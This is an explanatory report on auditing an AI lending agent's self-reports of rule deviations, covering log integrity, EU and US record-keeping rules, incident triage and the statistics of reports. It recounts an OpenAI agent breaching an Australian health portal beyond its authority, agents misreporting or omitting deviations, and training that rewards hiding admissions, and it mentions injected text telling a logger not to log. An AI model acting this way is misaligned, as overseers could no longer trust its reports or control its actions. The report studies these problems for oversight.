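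The lender has no good reason to assume the losses are random. A session that crashes or runs out of time may be the one in which the agent ran into trouble, and it may end before the software prompts the agent for a self-report. SWE-agent lost records specifically when the model's reply was irregular. The lender should therefore match records across the systems by request number, not just compare totals, and then have someone examine a sample of the missing cases. It should also look for self-reports without a matching decision, since these may come from tests or be fabricated.

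Calculating C separately for different kinds of request also helps. If self-reports are missing for all 1,000 requests that exceed €10,000, overall coverage can still be 99%, even though coverage is zero for the requests Rule 2 applies to.

The result also depends heavily on which records the lender decides to expect. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model, and every expected tool call made over the protocol it supports. Completeness was only 0.652 when measured against all the kinds of evidence that the ten test scenarios declared, because the system does not yet capture some kinds of event. The lender could likewise have a self-report for every decision but no record of which documents the agent opened, so it should calculate coverage separately for each type of record.

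Brömme stresses that even C = 1 does not prove completeness. If an employee runs the agent through a test account and tells the borrower the outcome by phone, the payment and mail systems might both fail to count the decision.

### What each mechanism establishes

Brömme argues more broadly that "verifiable" means little until someone states what a reader can verify. His model breaks each claim about a record into six parts: the event, the property claimed, the mechanism that supports it, the assumptions, the limitation, and the threat it addresses. For the payslip request, the event is entry SR-412, and the property is that nobody has changed it since the night of 12 March. The mechanism is a hash with an outside timestamp, and the assumption is that the timestamping service is independent of the lender. The limitation is that the entry may have been wrong when the software wrote it, and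 the threat is a later rewrite.

The model is a draft that nobody has tested in a working system, but it is useful for correcting vague promises about secure logs. The table applies it to five common mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it establishes | What must hold | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hash** | The entry matches the one the software originally hashed | The reader has a reliable copy of the hash | That the entry is true, or that no others are missing |
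| **Signature** | The holder of a particular key signed the entry | The key is secret and belongs to the named person or system | That the signer was honest or had authority |
| **Outside timestamp** | The hash existed by the stated time | The service is independent of the operator | When the event happened, or whether the entry is true |
| **Sequence number** | A missing number reveals a gap | The agent does not assign the numbers | Events that never got a number, or records cut from the end |
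| **Logging path** | The event passed through the logger | The logger works correctly and nothing can silently bypass it | That no event took another route |

Sequence numbers are more useful the earlier the software assigns them. If the lender numbers self-reports as it stores them, there is no gap when the software never asked for a self-report on a decision. If it numbers incoming requests as they arrive, the missing self-report is visible. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for systems of several agents, numbers the entries separately for each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. An omission then leaves a visible gap, but again only on channels that pass through the logger.

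None of these mechanisms ensures that an entry is true. Nian and colleagues grade integrity separately, on a scale from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed, so a log can get the highest grade and still have poor coverage.

### Who should run the logger and hold the keys?

A component separate from the agent should write the lender's log, for the reason Sharif gives. It should sit between the agent and the tools and record each call as it passes. In Zhang's system, the agent carries out commands itself and then submits the results, so the protected log contains what the agent claims it did. *HANSARD* would put loggers at five points that an agent must pass in order to act: calls to the model, tool calls, messages to other agents, changes to memory, and delegation. The loggers must not be agents, so that text in a document, such as "do not log this request" in a borrower's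 letter, can't influence what they record.

The team that runs the agent shouldn't run the logger or hold its signing key either, because reported deviations make that team look bad. Brömme would place the agents, the evidence system and the audit function under separate management. The lender could have its security team run the logger and hold the key, its payments team supply the expected count, and its risk team read the results. A firm too small for this could use an outside logging service, or give its auditor read-only access and a copy of each nightly hash. Whoever checks the trail should get the public key from a separate source, since forged records would pass the signature check if the forger also supplied the key.

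*Hearsay* provides the best evidence that a second writer is worth having. The researchers kept a ledger outside the agent's software, at the points where that software calls the model and acts on its surroundings. They then used fixed rules to compare the ledger with the agent's own record in both directions. On 84 runs for which the researchers had set the rules in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. AI models given both the ledger and the record were no better at identifying what had gone wrong in the run than models given only the record, so the lender should leave this comparison to an ordinary program.

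The lender's document store can act as the second writer for the event log, but not for self-reports, because the agent doesn't open a document to produce one. The model's provider is a better candidate for those. In the *Hearsay* runs just described, the provider's stored copy of every call matched the researchers' ledger exactly. If the lender has contractual access to such copies, they would show whether the software requested each self-report and what the model returned.

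Separate teams work for the same management, which could order all of them to alter their records. Only evidence outside the lender's control would then be reliable: the timestamped hashes, the provider's copies, and the letters borrowers kept. If an intruder takes over the logger, the outside hashes protect the records up to the last hash sent before the break-in. The intruder can still change anything newer, and a reader can't trust what the logger writes afterwards.

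## What do laws and supervisors require of these records?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US record-keeping rules for finance and health require a deployer to ask an AI system whether it followed its policy, though some of them require logs. If a deployer stores self-reports anyway, authorities may be able to demand them, and an admission in one may trigger a reporting deadline.

### When the EU's duties begin

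The AI Act's strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which Annex III says include those used to evaluate people's creditworthiness. The lender's agent checks income to decide whether a borrower may defer a payment. This resembles a credit decision, although it doesn't involve a new loan. A cautious lender would assume that its agent is high-risk.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU product laws in Annex I. The reasons given in the Omnibus are late standards, late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. Pages written before the change still give August 2026, including the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which announced a consultation on incident reporting.

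The Omnibus did not change the wording of the articles on logs (Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26), according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a non-profit's copy of the regulation. Older commentary on what these articles require is therefore still useful, even if the dates it gives are wrong.

The start date for Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and serious incidents, is less clear. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but these two articles are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed sections. Nobody, then, probably has to report an incident with a lending agent under Article 73 before 2 December 2027, although the Omnibus does not say so explicitly.

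An agent already in use by then may stay outside the Act for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to such a system only if its design changes significantly after the duties begin. The lender's agent was already deciding requests in March 2026, so it might be exempt. But the article does not specify whether a new model release or a rewritten prompt counts as a significant change, and both are common. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so a benefits office's agent could be exempt only until then.

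### What to log, and for how long

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). These logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*).

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents, such as the period of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so it sets no mandatory fields for lending. If a lender's log recorded "document opened" twice without naming the documents, an authority could still argue that the log fails the general requirement of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose".

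Article 12 doesn't mention tamper-evidence either. Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident logs among their checks on human oversight, but they take this from a manual by ISACA, an association of IT auditors. An outside copy of the nightly hash would be good evidence for the lender to have, though Article 12 doesn't require one.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only the logs under the provider's or deployer's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires.

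Six months can be too short a minimum period for a lender to keep records. If these rules had applied to the payslip request of 12 March 2026, the period would have ended on 12 September. By then, a borrower who had postponed an instalment for a year might not have noticed a mistake.

The lender may also be a provider. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces a definition of "provider" that includes an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. A lender that builds its agent around a purchased model could therefore have both sets of duties. Article 25, as amended by the Omnibus, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The lender could use this agreement to obtain exact release identifiers and the supplier's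 stored copies of each call.

### Can an authority demand the self-reports?

None of these articles mentions a model's assessment of its own compliance. A self-report may count as an automatically generated log, because the lender's software requests one after every decision, no person writes it, and an admission can help identify a risk, which is one of the purposes in Article 12. But the article is about events, and "Rule 1 complied" is a judgement that may be wrong.

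The event is probably best understood as the model's statement. The log correctly records that the model reported a deviation from Rule 1 at 10:14:21, whether or not the agent deviated. If so, the lender should keep self-reports for at least as long as it keeps the event log.

Authorities may be able to get the self-reports even if the reports don't count as logs. *Article 21*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers that receive a reasoned request from an authority to supply the information and documentation needed to demonstrate conformity, and separately to give access to the logs under their control. Under Article 26(12), deployers must cooperate with authorities. The amended Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can request it from the provider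 or deployer. None of these provisions exempts records that a firm created voluntarily or text that a model wrote.

The EU's AI Office has broader powers. It can inspect premises, copy records in any medium and order a company to retain data. But it mainly supervises systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and the Omnibus excludes many systems provided by financial institutions from that supervision. The lender would therefore more likely deal with its national financial supervisor.

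The Act provides for fines for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so how the lender describes its records to the authority also matters. The lender can accurately describe its 97,420 clean entries as reports generated by the model. If its own sampling suggested that about 400 of them were wrong, presenting them as proof of 97,420 compliant decisions would be misleading.

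A lender could avoid these questions by not asking for self-reports. It would gain little by this for Rule 1, because the event log can show whether the system broke that rule. But the log may show nothing about Rule 3, so a lender worried about liability has an incentive not to ask about it. The Act does nothing specific to counter that incentive.

### Monitoring and serious incidents in the EU

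Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, using data from deployers and other sources. The provider must write a monitoring plan as part of the system's technical documentation. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a harmonised template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems.

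A provider could therefore include self-reports in its plan, but should do so only if it intends to follow them up. An authority that has read the plan can ask what happened to the 2,580 deviations the agent reported last year.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the provider where relevant. A deployer that has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use and tell the provider and the authority without undue delay. Regulated financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by following their sector's governance rules. This provision covers only monitoring, so they probably still have to report serious incidents.

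A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction that leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance that the Act does not require anyone to report an "incident" that is not serious. Most deviations from a lender's policy would therefore not have to be reported.

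The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines for the provider's report:

| Event | Latest time to report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

These are outer limits. In the general case, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If the provider needs more time to investigate, it can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

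A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the rules in Article 73 of the EU AI Act apply to the deployer. Under the draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

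Under Article 73, providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. Some financial firms may qualify for this exception, but it wouldn't help much with the lender's agent, because the deviation most likely to be serious, misuse of health information, is such an infringement.

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. In the record of the payslip request, the reviewer asked for a prompt change the next day, which was sensible for a minor deviation. After a serious incident, the lender should preserve the old prompt and test the new one on a copy of the system.

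### US rules for credit, securities, health and banking

If the lender also served US borrowers, *Regulation B* would require it to give applicants, directly or on request, the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. Those reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular in 2023 that applied this requirement to AI, and withdrew it in May 2025. But *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) points out that the requirement is in the regulation itself, and that the 2026 amendments did not change it.

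An admission under Rule 4 would show directly that a notice may be wrong. Suppose the refusal letter gives low income as the main reason, but the self-report gives the hospital stay. Regulation B excuses inadvertent errors in such notices if the creditor had reasonable procedures to avoid them, and requires the creditor to correct them as soon as possible after discovery. It is unclear whether a model's misleading reason counts as an inadvertent error. Models are also poor at identifying what influenced their answers, so the lender can't simply copy the reason from the self-report into a new letter, and a person would have to reconsider the request.

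Regulation B may not require notice when a lender refuses payment relief to a borrower who is already behind on payments, because its definition of adverse action excludes action taken on an account in connection with a default or delinquency. It clearly does require notice when a lender refuses a new loan.

For consumer credit, the creditor must keep the application and the recorded information used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. A self-report made before the decision could be part of that information if the software used it to send the agent back for the second document. A self-report made after the decision letter is less clearly covered, but the creditor would be unwise to delete it before the 25 months end.

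Guda and colleagues describe their agent system for automating identity checks for a consumer credit product. Internal audit, rather than simulated attacks, revealed the most consequential failures. The system logged tool calls, but nobody could match them to the decisions they belonged to. An outdated policy in the document store also made the agents demand checks that some customers no longer needed. This is one team's account of its own project, but both faults would also undermine self-reports; for example, an agent that reads an outdated policy can honestly report that it complied.

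SEC Rule 17a-4 governs how long broker-dealers must keep specified business records and in what form. A firm that stores them electronically can use a format that prevents changes, or a system with a complete time-stamped audit trail that lets the firm recreate the original after any change or deletion. The rule doesn't mention self-reports, but it covers communications relating to the firm's business, which could include a self-report that an AI system emails to the compliance team. If a self-report is a required record and wrongly states that there was no deviation, a reviewer can't simply replace it with a corrected version.

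The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires *audit controls*, which are mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information. A hospital that stored an agent's self-reports but never examined its activity would meet only the recording half of this requirement. The self-reports also couldn't replace access logs, because the rule concerns what happened in the system. HIPAA covers health-care providers, insurers, clearinghouses and their contractors, so the lender isn't covered just because a borrower uploads a hospital letter.

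US banks long followed SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on managing model risk. Guda and colleagues report that SR 26-2 replaced it on 17 April 2026 and explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, leaving them to a bank's general risk management. A checklist that applies SR 11-7 to a lending agent is therefore out of date. The new guidance may still apply to a conventional credit-scoring model that the agent calls. Supervisors can still ask how the bank controls the agent, but SR 26-2 sets no specific standard for the agent's records.

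### Outside audits mostly concern developers

Several recent measures deal with outside scrutiny of AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let approved private bodies run a voluntary certification scheme for AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. California's AB 1405, under its 2025 text, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Lawmakers often rewrite such bills, so a company should check the current versions before relying on these descriptions.

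On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary and legally unenforceable accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Most deployers aren't covered by any of these measures. The lender didn't sign the accord, and using someone else's model for payment relief doesn't make it a model developer. The lender could learn something about the model from an audit of the model's developer, but not whether its own agent opened both documents for each request.

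The EU's high-risk rules probably wouldn't require an outside audit of the lender either. Buscemi and colleagues describe two ways to demonstrate conformity: internal control by the provider, or assessment by a notified body, which is an accredited outside organisation. The Omnibus's list of codes for notified bodies includes agentic AI as a technology, but the only Annex III uses on the list are biometric. The provider of a lending agent would therefore assess its own system, but would still need evidence that an authority can verify.

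### Which admissions would set off a deadline?

The admission in the payslip entry, SR-412, would probably not trigger a report to an authority, even after December 2027, because the agent broke the lender's own rule, the second document supported the income, and the borrower got the relief. If many requests showed the same fault, the lender might have to inform the provider as part of its monitoring.

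A deviation from Rule 2 could be more serious. If the agent refuses to postpone payment of €12,000 without referring the case to a person, the lender may have bypassed the human oversight that the system's instructions require. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect someone. The lender set the €10,000 limit itself, so staying under it doesn't make a fully automated decision lawful.

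A breach of Rule 3 is the most likely to lead to a report under Article 73. The GDPR generally forbids the use of health data unless an exception applies, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If a hospital note led to an unlawful refusal, this could infringe obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Act's definition sets no minimum number of people affected, so a single case might count, though Commission guidance could narrow this.

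The two-day limit could also apply if the lender runs the same agent in several countries, because one faulty prompt could cause a widespread infringement. The Act defines this to include the same unlawful practice by one operator, occurring at the same time in at least three member states and harming people's collective interests.

Article 73 doesn't define when an organisation "becomes aware" of an incident. Suppose that on 10 January 2028 the agent refuses a request and reports having used health information. An analyst reads the entry on 17 January, and a reviewer confirms on 21 January that the refusal was unlawful.

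| Possible moment of awareness | Date | End of the 15-day period |
|---|---|---|
| Software stores the admission | 10 January | 25 January |
| Analyst reads it | 17 January | 1 February |
| Reviewer confirms it | 21 January | 5 February |

At the lender, 38% of reported deviations never happened, which is a good reason not to say the lender knows of a serious incident until it has confirmed the report. But if only confirmation counted, a firm could put off the deadline by leaving reports unread. An authority could reasonably argue that a lender that built a system to detect deviations can't claim ignorance of what it detected. Counting from the date someone reads the report is a plausible compromise, but nothing in the article establishes it.

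The safest approach is to count from the date of storage and send an incomplete first report if the review isn't finished. Under the two-day limit, the first report would be due by 12 January, five days before the analyst opened the entry. The software should therefore alert a person as soon as the agent reports a deviation from Rule 3. The lender gets only about seven deviation reports a day across all four rules, so this would take little staff time.

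If the lender is only the deployer, it must inform the provider immediately once it has "identified" a serious incident. That word suggests more certainty than "becomes aware". But the provider's 15 days may run, "where applicable", from when the deployer becomes aware, so a slow review at the lender could use up the provider's time. Their contract should set a deadline for passing on unconfirmed cases.

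A self-report that mentions a borrower's hospital stay may itself create a personal data breach under the GDPR if analysts with no right to see health data can read it. The lender would then have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. This duty is already in force, and it would apply even if the agent had followed all four rules.

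## How can an internal risk team use the reports?

Before the first serious report arrives, the lender's risk team has to settle questions such as who should read an admission and who may halt the agent. A 72-hour deadline leaves little time to work this out afterward.

Suppose that in 2027, the agent's second year at the lender, the lender has rewritten the prompt in response to the payslip case. The new prompt stresses the two documents and asks the agent to mention any doubt. The agent now deviates on 1% of its 100,000 requests instead of 2%. It still reports 80% of its deviations, but it also wrongly reports a deviation on 2% of compliant requests, up from 1%.

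### From arrival to closure

On 4 May 2027 the agent refuses to postpone three instalments of €4,000 each. Its self-report reads: "Rule 2 deviated. I treated €4,000 as the amount. The total is €12,000 and I did not refer the request."

The software stores the entry and looks for other reports on the same request, so that two people don't investigate the same event. A program then compares the report with the form and the event log. The form gives a total of €12,000 and the log contains no referral, so the program confirms the deviation within seconds.

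The team then grades the report's severity by how much harm the decision could do and how soon that harm becomes hard to undo. This borrower's next instalment is due on 15 May, and missing it could damage their credit record, so the team grades the report as high. The same deviation on an approval might have rated medium.

The reviewer suspends collection that afternoon and gives the request to a colleague, who grants it. The team also has to decide whether the agent may keep handling such requests. Until the team knows the cause, it sends every request with several instalments to a person. This takes some staff time but is easy to reverse, so the team doesn't need to wait for the investigation to end.

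The agent says it misread "amount", but the team should treat this as a hypothesis because models explain their own behaviour poorly. The team searches the records for similar requests and finds 40 with a total above €10,000 and individual instalments below it. The agent decided 25 of these itself and reported the deviation in only six, so the search has uncovered 19 deviations that would otherwise never have reached the queue. The team then replays all 40 requests several times on a test copy, with the old wording and with "total amount postponed". If the agent repeats the mistake only under the old wording, its explanation was probably right.

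The lender rewrites Rule 2 and records that "amount" had always meant the total, so the 25 decisions count as deviations. It also adds a software check that refers any form above €10,000 before it reaches the agent. The check is the better fix because it doesn't depend on how a model interprets the rule.

The lender then tells the affected borrowers and, where the law requires it, the authorities, whose deadlines may already be running. It should also tell the model's provider, since other lenders may use the same model with a similar rule. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes what can happen when a warning isn't shared. In 1974 an airline crew misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport and narrowly missed a mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, in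 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake at the same place and flew into the mountaintop, killing everyone on board.

The case can be closed once a person has made a new decision on each of the 25 requests and the gate has passed its tests. Someone other than the author of the fix should close it and set a date to search the log again for the same pattern.

### A slow escalation: the Medicare portal

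In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website. The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After it failed to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. The case took three months to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* has a timeline based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

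| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent gets into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email | 1 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 4 |
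| 19 September | Prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 4 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts the days from 18 June, which was still the date in the US when the agent gained access.

The timeline contains no self-report by the agent. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company was later spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases. A self-report might have shortened the first 54 days, but only if the agent had recognised and admitted what it had done and someone had read the admission. Nobody has published evidence on whether the agent would have recognised and admitted it.

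The next 29 days of delay had a different cause, because OpenAI already knew about the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that the company attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more before contacting anyone, and had since learned that informing people is better even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

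The email went to an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. After finding the message, they spent several days validating it before taking the portal offline, and they rated the impact as low. The rating was defensible if judged only on data exposure, since OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "obviously unacceptable".

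A severity scale that measures only harm will tend to rate an agent's unauthorized actions too low, so the lender should also grade how far the agent exceeded its authority. If the agent found an employee's password in a file and used it to open a borrower's bank statement, the borrower might lose nothing, yet the case should reach the head of risk the same day.

The lender could also set a time limit for each step instead of one for the whole process, and automatically alert a more senior person when a step runs over. For notices to outsiders, it needs a named contact at each organisation and someone to make sure the contact has received the notice. A short template that separates what the lender has confirmed from what it is still checking would make Kwon's lesson about partial information easy to follow.

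### Sorting 2,780 reports

The lender's agent produces too many reports for all of them to get this attention. In the second year it deviates on 1,000 requests and reports 800 of those deviations. It also wrongly reports a deviation on 2% of the 99,000 compliant requests, which makes 1,980 false reports.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| **Deviations** | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| **Correctly reported** | 1,600 | 800 |
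| **Missed** | 400 | 200 |
| **False reports** | 980 | 1,980 |
| **All reports** | 2,580 | 2,780 |
| **Share of reports that are real** | 62% | 28.8% |

If each report takes 20 minutes to review, reviewers would spend 927 hours a year on 2,780 reports, including 660 hours on deviations that never happened. Reviewers who find nothing in seven out of ten reports may also start to skim, and so dismiss some real deviations.

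Most of this work doesn't need a person. Suppose that each report concerns one rule, in these proportions:

| Rule | Reports | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Two documents** | 1,900 | 520 | 1,380 |
| **2. Refer above €10,000** | 180 | 80 | 100 |
| **3. No health information** | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| **4. True reason for refusal** | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| **All** | 2,780 | 800 | 1,980 |

A program can check the 2,080 reports on Rules 1 and 2 against the form, the event log and the document store's access list. Suppose it refutes 1,400 because the agent did open both documents or did refer the request, confirms 580, and can't settle the other 100 because a record is missing or ambiguous. Of those 100, 20 are real deviations.

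Severity grading then splits the 580 confirmed deviations into two groups. In 430 of them, the agent approved a small amount after reading only one of the two documents, and the software finds that the other document supports the stated income. The team can study these together. The remaining 150 need individual attention because the agent refused the request, exceeded the €10,000 limit or relied on an income figure that the second document contradicts.

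| Reports for individual review | Number | Real |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules 3 and 4** | 700 | 200 |
| **Rules 1 and 2, unsettled** | 100 | 20 |
| **Rules 1 and 2, confirmed and more serious** | 150 | 150 |
| **All** | 950 | 370 |

The queue has shrunk by about two thirds and would take 317 hours to review at the same pace. The share of real reports has risen from 28.8% to 39%. Reviewers will probably slow down, though, because nearly three quarters of the queue now concerns Rules 3 and 4, for which they have to read the file.

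The program can also wrongly refute a true report, for example when the access list records a document as served but the transfer failed. The team should therefore reopen a random sample of the 1,400 refuted reports and keep all 1,400 in the trail.

A lender with such a program has no reason to limit it to reported deviations. If recall is 80% for every rule, 150 of the 200 missed deviations fall under Rules 1 and 2, and running the program on all 100,000 requests could catch most of them. The self-reports on those rules would then be useful mainly for the agent's explanation of how it interpreted the rule and as an ongoing check on its reporting. Finding the other 50 missed deviations, which fall under Rules 3 and 4, would still require sampling entries that report no deviation.

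The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976, uses people to handle a similar load. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send it reports of incidents and hazards, and it received 106,087 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and the staff combine reports on the same event. NASA records a broad category for every report but analyzes only some in detail. If a hazard is urgent, ASRS sends an alert bulletin to whoever can fix it. If it is less urgent, ASRS sends a notice for information. By the end of 2023 the system had issued 7,436 alerts from 2,068,784 reports, or about one for every 278. A scheme can evidently be worth running even if very few reports lead to urgent action, as long as someone sorts them quickly.

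### What a rising count means

The lender's reports rose by 8% in the second year while its deviations halved. A manager who saw only the count would think the new prompt had made the agent worse. The number of reports depends on several things at once:

reports = N × [d × r + (1 − d) × f]

Here N is the number of requests with a self-report, d is the share of those requests on which the agent deviates, r is the agent's recall, and f is its false-report rate. For the second year, the formula gives 100,000 × (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02), or 2,780 reports of a deviation.

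When deviations are rare, a change in the false-report rate can affect the number of reports more than a change in the agent's conduct does. The lender would get 990 more reports if the false-report rate rose from 2% to 3%, but only 780 more if the agent deviated twice as often.

Counting only confirmed reports removes the false ones, but it doesn't show how many deviations went unreported. The 800 confirmed deviations could be 80% of 1,000 or 40% of 2,000. If the confirmed count doubled to 1,600, the agent might be deviating twice as often, or it might have started reporting deviations that it previously left out. To find out which, the team needs an independent estimate of recall. For Rules 1 and 2, it can get one by running the program on every request.

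Aviation has had the same difficulty for decades. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but that doesn't mean flying became 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many aircraft. NASA doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so even a careful count of them doesn't establish how many events occurred.

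A falling count is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) collects reports from small operators under a similar programme. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested seasonal effects and better safety as reasons, but added that members might simply be reporting less.

Unlike NASA, the lender's risk team knows how many opportunities the agent had to report a deviation, because the lender's software asks the agent about every decision. The team should show the number of opportunities next to the number of reports, along with the version of the question and the share of reports that reviewers confirmed.

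### Quieter models and softer questions

Managers often want a number to go down, and the number of reported deviations can go down without any change in conduct. Suppose the lender compares its agent with one built on another model, over 100,000 requests each:

| | Present model | Quieter model |
|---|---|---|
| **Deviations** | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| **Correctly reported** | 800 | 600 |
| **Missed** | 200 | 2,400 |
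| **False reports** | 1,980 | 194 |
| **All reports** | 2,780 | 794 |
| **Share of reports that are real** | 28.8% | 76% |

The model that files fewer reports deviates three times as often as the other, but it reports only a fifth of its deviations and rarely makes a false report. It looks better in every respect on a dashboard, because its reports take less than a third of the review time and are usually correct. Someone may choose it in good faith, since the dashboard doesn't show the 2,400 deviations it failed to report. To avoid this mistake, the lender has to test both models on cases where it already knows which rules the agent broke.

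Changing the question is an even easier way to lower the count. If someone replaces the rule-by-rule question with "Mention any significant problems", an agent that opened only the payslip can answer "None" without saying anything plainly false. The count falls the next day, though nobody has altered a record. The trail contains the new wording, but readers will notice it only if they look. The risk team should therefore have to approve any change to the question, and should run both versions side by side for a few weeks.

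Developers can also be tempted to withhold what they already know. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not disclose an incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site, and that it confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The allegation is about employees, not a model's self-reports, but a company in that position might not welcome a model that documents its own misconduct.

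### Training against admissions

The lender could do more lasting damage by using the agent's reports to train it. Suppose the lender fine-tunes the agent and subtracts a point for every self-report that mentions a deviation, because each one takes time to review. The agent can avoid the penalty by following the rules more closely or by no longer mentioning deviations. Both earn the same score, but the second is probably easier to learn because it only changes the report's wording.

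A more careful lender might penalise only confirmed deviations, but this can fail in nearly the same way. If the lender learns of deviations mainly through self-reports, it will penalise the agent for the 800 it admitted and not for the 200 it failed to report. Training will then associate the penalty with the admission instead of the conduct the lender meant to punish, without any intent on the agent's part.

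These arguments rest on how training works, not on measurements of a lending agent, but they suggest a safer arrangement. The lender can penalise deviations it finds through the log, whether or not the agent admitted them, and score the report only for accuracy, as OpenAI's confession method does with its separate honesty reward. The lender should also make sure that reviewers' complaints about false reports don't become a general penalty on admissions.

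Economists had worked out a version of this problem for people long before. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell considered an authority that catches only some offenders. Suppose it catches one in ten and fines them €10,000, so that an offence costs an offender €1,000 on average. The authority can then offer anyone who reports themselves a fine of just under €1,000. Offending is hardly any cheaper than before, so the offer barely weakens deterrence, but reporting is now slightly better than hiding. In general:

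fine for a reporter ≤ p × fine for an offender who hides and is caught

where p is the chance of being caught. The authority saves money because it no longer has to find the people who report. Offenders gain too, since they pay a certain, small fine instead of risking a large one. But the authority must go on investigating people who have not reported, or p falls to zero and nobody has a reason to come forward.

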